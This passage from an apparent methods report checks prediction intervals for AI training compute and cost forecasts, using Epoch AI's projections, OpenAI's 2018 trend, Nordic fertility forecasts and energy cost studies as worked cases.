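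Each investment scenario has its own 80% interval, which covers uncertainty in hardware performance per dollar, training time and the distribution of compute among models. Epoch AI found that the first two hardly affect the counts, while switching between the distributions of two very different years can change the counts by up to a factor of two. None of the three intervals covers uncertainty in investment, which differs by a factor of 33 between the lowest and highest scenarios.

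These intervals are conditional. In the median scenario, the count has an 80% chance of falling in the range if investment, the number of models and their concentration near the frontier follow the assumed paths. The interval doesn't measure how likely those paths are. Epoch AI presents the outer two scenarios as plausible extremes and attaches no probability to either, so the full range across the scenarios, 61 to 528, isn't an 80% interval. Epoch AI says that the conservative combination of low investment and high concentration isn't necessarily likely.

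A user who wants an unconditional interval has to supply the missing scenario weights. Suppose, for illustration, that the median scenario has a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and that each scenario's 80% interval extends by a factor of 1.5 on either side of its central count. The 80% interval for the number of models by 2030 would then be about 160 to 350 within the median scenario, but about 56 to 570 for the mixture of all three scenarios.

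Kumar and Manning's intervals account for more sources of uncertainty, because they vary growth and concentration together in a single simulation. The intervals still depend on the assumed split between training and other uses, and on the database. Kumar and Manning say the intervals don't allow for the smaller models missing from the database. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP in 2025, of which only 156 were notable.

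The two forecasts are close for the start of 2027, with Kumar and Manning's median at 24 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and Epoch AI's at about 30. For the start of 2028, Kumar and Manning's median is 47, with a 90% interval of 27 to 81, while Epoch AI's median is about 80, near the top of that interval. The forecasts differ this much even though both groups started from the same database and published within six weeks of each other.

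Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. With data up to 2022, its predictions for 2024 were off by an average of five models across four thresholds, and with data up to 2019, by 8.5. Unlike the retrodiction, this test held back data from the later years. But Epoch AI reports only the average errors, not how many counts fell inside the intervals, and it extended the compute trend directly instead of deriving it from investment. To test a conditional interval properly, a forecaster has to check that the inputs followed the scenario before checking whether the count fell inside the interval. If investment ends up between two scenarios, a count outside all three intervals doesn't show that any of them was wrong.

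## Checking intervals against what happened

To check a 90% interval, a forecaster has to issue many of them and count how often the outcome falls inside. Waiting years for outcomes is rarely practical, so most checks are hindcasts, in which the forecaster uses only what was known at a past date to forecast later years whose outcomes are now on record. Farmer and Lafond prefer this to measuring how well a model fits the whole record, because it is closer to real forecasting. They consider it particularly important when the model is wrong in some way, as any simple model of technology probably is.

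### Running the test

A test of cost intervals has five steps:

1. Choose a past date, say the end of 2020, and use the dataset as it stood then. Deleting later models from today's copy is not enough, because analysts have since revised old estimates and added old models.
2. Fix the method before looking at any outcomes, including the rule for choosing models, the estimation window and the probability level.
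3. Forecast every later year that now has an outcome, with an interval for each.
4. Move the date forward by a year and repeat.
5. Count the share of outcomes inside their intervals, separately for each horizon.

The horizons need separate counts because an interval can be too narrow at one and too wide at another, as happens with interpolated paths.

Coverage alone is easy to satisfy. A forecaster who gave an absurdly wide interval nine times and an impossible one the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) therefore recommends intervals that are as narrow as possible while still covering about the right share of outcomes. The interval score combines the two aims in one number, and a lower score is better. For an interval with a probability of 1 − α, the formula in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) amounts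 to

score = upper end − lower end + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses the interval

The distance is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the interval adds 20 times as much to the score as a unit of width. Training costs should go into the formula as logs, because in dollars the most expensive years would dominate the average.

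The table shows scores for three 90% intervals for next year's cost in the running example. The last column is the average score over many years if growth is 2.4 times a year and K is 0.4, as assumed.

| Interval | Score if cost is $250 million | Score if cost is $350 million | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million to $290 million (growth-rate interval) | 0.37 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| $124 million to $463 million (known drift and K) | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.65 |
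| $107 million to $536 million (drift and K estimated) | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.74 |

The narrowest interval scores best when the cost is $250 million, so an overconfident forecast can score well in a single year. Over many years, the narrowest interval scores worst of the three, and the interval with the correct ends scores best. Very wide intervals also score poorly. An interval from $24 million to $2.4 billion would practically never miss, but it would score 4.6 every time.

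When forecasters publish intervals at several probability levels, they can average the scores across levels to get a weighted interval score. *EpiFlow* (2026) calls this score the de facto standard for epidemic forecasts and uses 11 intervals per forecast. Forecasts of training compute usually come with a single interval, so averaging is of little use for them.

### Fifteen forecasts from five years

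In *EpiFlow*, coverage on a given date is the share of locations whose intervals contain the actual value. Training cost has only one frontier, so a forecaster has to measure coverage across dates instead, and there are few years to count.

Suppose the series has ten yearly changes and the forecaster estimates the drift and K from five at a time. That leaves five starting dates and 15 forecasts, of which five look one year ahead and one looks five years ahead. All 15 depend on the same five new shocks. An unusual change in the middle year of the test affects 12 of the 15 forecasts, through the outcome in nine and the estimated drift in the other three.

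Five one-year forecasts are too few to estimate coverage well. The chance that all five outcomes fall inside their intervals is 59% if the intervals have 90% coverage, and 17% if they have only 70%. About 70 independent forecasts are needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting that intervals stated as 90% actually cover 80% of outcomes. A single series of non-overlapping five-year forecasts would take 350 years to produce that many.

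Farmer and Lafond dealt with this problem by pooling 53 technologies and simulating the effect of overlapping forecasts. Forecasters of training cost have no comparable set of data series. Splitting the data by developer adds less independent evidence than it seems to, since a chip shortage or an investment boom would affect all developers at once. The evidence for compute and cost is therefore mostly single forecasts, and the reasons for a miss are more informative than the number of misses.

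### Epoch AI's 2022 projection

In 2022, Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest models to 2080, using a dataset of more than a hundred notable models going back to 1952. Since about 2010 compute had doubled every six months, or grown 4 times a year. Before that it had doubled about every 20 months, roughly in line with Moore's law. Epoch AI assumed that the fast trend would eventually give way to the slow one and simulated 10,000 paths. For each path it took three steps:

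1. Resample the models from each era and fit a line, which gives one fast and one slow growth rate.
2. Draw a date for the end of the fast trend. The draw came from one of three scenarios, in which fast growth lasts about 8, 12 or 18 more years. Epoch AI gave them weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.
3. Let the growth rate slide smoothly from fast to slow.

The scenarios differ in how quickly computation becomes cheaper, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever. In the 8-year scenario the cost of computation takes 12 years to fall by a factor of ten, and in the 18-year scenario only four. In the third step, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean:

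growth rate in year t = fast rate^w × slow rate^(1 − w)

w = exp[−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (end date − 2022)²)]

The weight w starts at 1 and falls with time. Epoch AI says it is one half at the end date, but the formula gives 0.61.

These are smooth paths in the demographers' sense, with a few random draws at the start and no yearly shocks afterwards. For 2025 the median was 10^25.90 FLOP, or 7.9×10²⁵, with a range of 10^25.33 to 10^26.14. The range extends a factor of 3.7 below the median but only 1.7 above it, so it is more likely the middle 95% of the paths than two standard deviations around the median, which is how Epoch AI describes it.

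Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 in July 2025, about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, is 6.3 times the median forecast for 2025 and 3.6 times the upper end of that year's range. It almost equals the lower end of the range for 2030, which is 10^26.71 (about 5.1×10²⁶) FLOP. The estimate is uncertain, but even a third of it would be above the range for 2025.

Epoch AI said these were "projections, not predictions", meant to show what past trends imply rather than its best guess. The miss is therefore not evidence about Epoch AI's judgment in 2022, but it shows the risk of using such a range as a prediction interval.

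Epoch AI doesn't say when in 2025 the figure applies. If it applies to the start of the year, the formula implies a starting value of about 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and a median of 1.3×10²⁶ by July 2025. The next table starts from these values and changes one assumption at a time, using the 8-year scenario. The upper ends of the intervals are approximate.

| Version of the projection | Median, July 2025 (FLOP) | Upper end (FLOP) |
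|---|---|---|
| As published, carried forward to July | 1.3×10²⁶ | 2.5×10²⁶ |
| Without any slowdown | 2.2×10²⁶ | 4.2×10²⁶ |
| Fast growth of 5 times a year instead of 4 | 2.5×10²⁶ | 4.8×10²⁶ |
| With yearly shocks, K assumed to be 0.4 | 1.3×10²⁶ | 6.6×10²⁶ |

The heavy weight on an early slowdown explains only part of the miss. It has little effect over three years, and removing it would still leave Grok 4 outside the range. It has a larger effect on the range for 2030, which spans nearly three orders of magnitude.

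Yearly shocks make the most difference to the upper end of the range. With K at 0.4, the value the running example assumes for cost, they would have put Grok 4 inside the range without moving the median. This is only an illustration because nobody has measured K for training compute, but a K of zero was certainly too low.

The growth rate matters nearly as much. Epoch AI fitted the rate to all notable models since 2010, but the table of results is for the largest model. Compute at the frontier has grown faster, by a factor of 5 a year.

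A starting value taken from the fitted line, which describes an average notable model, could have caused the same kind of error. That seems unlikely here, because tracing Grok 4's compute back to the start of 2022 at 5 times a year gives 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP, very close to the 1.7×10²⁴ that the formula implies. But if Epoch AI's figure is for the end of 2025, the implied starting value is only 6.4×10²³ FLOP, about a third of the traced value, and would explain part of the error.

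The projection probably combined a starting value for the largest models with a growth rate for all of them. With fivefold growth, no slowdown and the higher starting value, the median for July 2025 would have been 4.9×10²⁶, almost the same as the estimate for Grok 4.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

A better-known trend, published in 2018, turned out too steep. *AI and Compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing by a factor of 11.5 a year.

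Growth since then has been much slower. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute trend for top-5 language models has risen by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At a growth rate of 5 times a year, that increase takes 5.7 years. Doubling every 3.4 months would have multiplied compute by about 1.2 million in the same time.

The 3.4-month doubling time described past growth and came without a prediction interval. If a forecaster in 2018 had used a random walk with that growth rate as its drift, estimated from six yearly changes, and with K at 0.4, the 90% interval seven years ahead would have extended a factor of 23 either side of the central forecast. If frontier compute grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since about 2018, it would end up at about 1/1,200 of the central forecast. K would have had to be about 0.9 for the interval to contain that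 outcome.

Including yearly shocks is therefore not enough to make an interval safe. Here, most of the error came from the drift. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems, would have steepened a trend line ending in 2018, although they flatten one starting that year. One early warning came from Carey (2018), which argued that compute could not keep outpacing Moore's law by such a wide margin for many years. Epoch AI later adapted that analysis for its slowdown scenarios.

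### Errors in Nordic fertility forecasts

Demographers have more past forecasts to check. In the collection edited by Lutz and Goldstein, Keilman and Pham (2004) compare the widths of model-based intervals for fertility in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland with the errors that official forecasters made. The comparison shows whether the intervals were a realistic size, though it doesn't count how often outcomes fell inside them.

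The model forecasts the log of the fertility rate from data for 1900 to 2000 and allows the size of the shocks to change over time. Keilman and Pham simulated it 5,000 times for each country, drawing new parameters each time so that the intervals include estimation error. They also included a small chance of another world war or a pandemic like the Spanish flu. For comparison, they collected official forecasts made since about 1970 and calculated the standard deviation of the errors at each horizon. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 67% interval is two standard deviations wide.

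| Country | Official forecast series | Model, 5 years ahead | Official errors, 5 years ahead | Model, 10 years ahead | Official errors, 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 31 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Denmark | 51 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Sweden | 23 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Finland | 34 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The widths are in children per woman. The two sources roughly agree for Denmark and Finland, but for Norway and Sweden the errors five years ahead were about twice as large as the model implies. If future official forecasts have similar errors, a 67% interval of the model's width would contain the outcome only about 37% of the time in Norway and 43% in Sweden.

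Keilman and Pham attribute the large errors to a steep fall in Norwegian fertility in the early 1970s and to strong swings in Sweden around 1990. Many overlapping forecasts missed the same event, so Norway's 31 series contain far fewer than 31 independent tests. The standard deviations stop rising at longer horizons because the data end in 2000 and the few long forecasts all refer to the fairly stable 1990s. Any hindcast of training cost would have this problem too, because its longest forecasts would all end in the same one or two years.

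Keilman and Pham compared their model's intervals for horizons of up to 50 years with the twentieth-century errors of naive forecasts, which assume that fertility will stay at its current level. The two matched quite well, at roughly 0.75 to 0.85 children per woman for a 67% interval 50 years ahead. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model was estimated from the same century of data. Changing the base period to 1945–2000 narrowed the 95% interval by 1.4 children per woman for Norway and widened it by 1.2 for Sweden. Keilman and Pham conclude only that the past errors give no sign that their intervals are too wide.

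Official high and low variants look much worse by the same standard. Keilman, Pham and Hetland (2001), in *Norges usikre demografiske framtid*, used time-series models to estimate the probability that Norwegian fertility would stay between the official variants. The probability was 46% for 2010, 31% for 2030 and 24% for 2050. For life expectancy, it was just over a third in the first decade and just over 60% in 2050. These are model estimates, not counts of outcomes. On these estimates, a user who took the fertility range for 2050 as a 90% interval would be wrong about three times in four instead of once in ten.

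### Energy costs and expert ranges

The closest test of whether a cost forecaster should use a statistical model or a panel of experts comes from energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) produced forecasts from various past years and compared them with actual costs in 2019. They had both expert forecasts and cost data for six technologies. Their models projected costs as a function of either time, as Farmer and Lafond do, or how much of the technology had been deployed.

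The models' 90% intervals contained the 2019 costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. When Meng and colleagues forecast costs for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'.

Both methods' median forecasts were too high for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from a research center affiliated with one of the study's authors. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason is structural change across the energy sector, driven by policy and market forces. If so, the six results are not fully independent, since the same change lowered several costs together. All the forecasts also ended in the same year, at most ten years after they began. Meng and colleagues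 do not claim that models beat experts in general.

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, also report from earlier reviews that experts are often seriously overconfident, with outcomes too often outside their ranges. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. Wind power forecasts missed in the opposite direction. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell so fast after a 2015 survey that experts asked in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than the first survey had predicted.

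It may help to ask experts about a technology's characteristics and use data to set the cost ranges. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customization it needs. They then used past data on similar technologies to turn the ratings into cost ranges. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. Overlap doesn't measure coverage, and wide ranges overlap easily, but combining expert judgment and data in this way is sensible. For training cost, forecasters could ask experts how soon a data center will open or how long a training run will last, and estimate the size of the yearly shocks from data.

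### Signs that an interval is too narrow

Most published intervals for compute and cost are for future years, but a reader can still check them in several ways.

- Past yearly changes would often have fallen outside the one-year interval. Center the interval on average past growth and count the misses. With ten past changes and a correct 90% interval, three or more misses would occur only about 7% of the time.
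- The width comes from how closely a line fits past data. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that intervals based on such in-sample errors are too tight, because the line has already adjusted to the data.
- The method treats its estimated parameters as exact. Keilman, in a study for Statistics Norway, found that ignoring errors in the coefficients understated the uncertainty of future fertility.
- The starting value and the growth rate come from different samples. Any mismatch between them grows with the horizon, and resampling either one will not reveal it.
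- A small, reasonable change in the assumptions moves the central forecast to the edge of the interval. In Epoch AI's 2022 projection, raising growth from 4 to 5 times a year moves the median for July 2025 to 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP, which is where the original range ends.
- The forecaster's own revisions keep leaving the old interval. For a well-calibrated forecaster this should happen even less often than misses by the outcome itself, because part of the uncertainty is still unresolved when the forecast changes. The wind experts halved their forecast for 2050 within five years, so a range for 2050 that extended less than a factor of two below the first forecast would already have failed, 30 years early.
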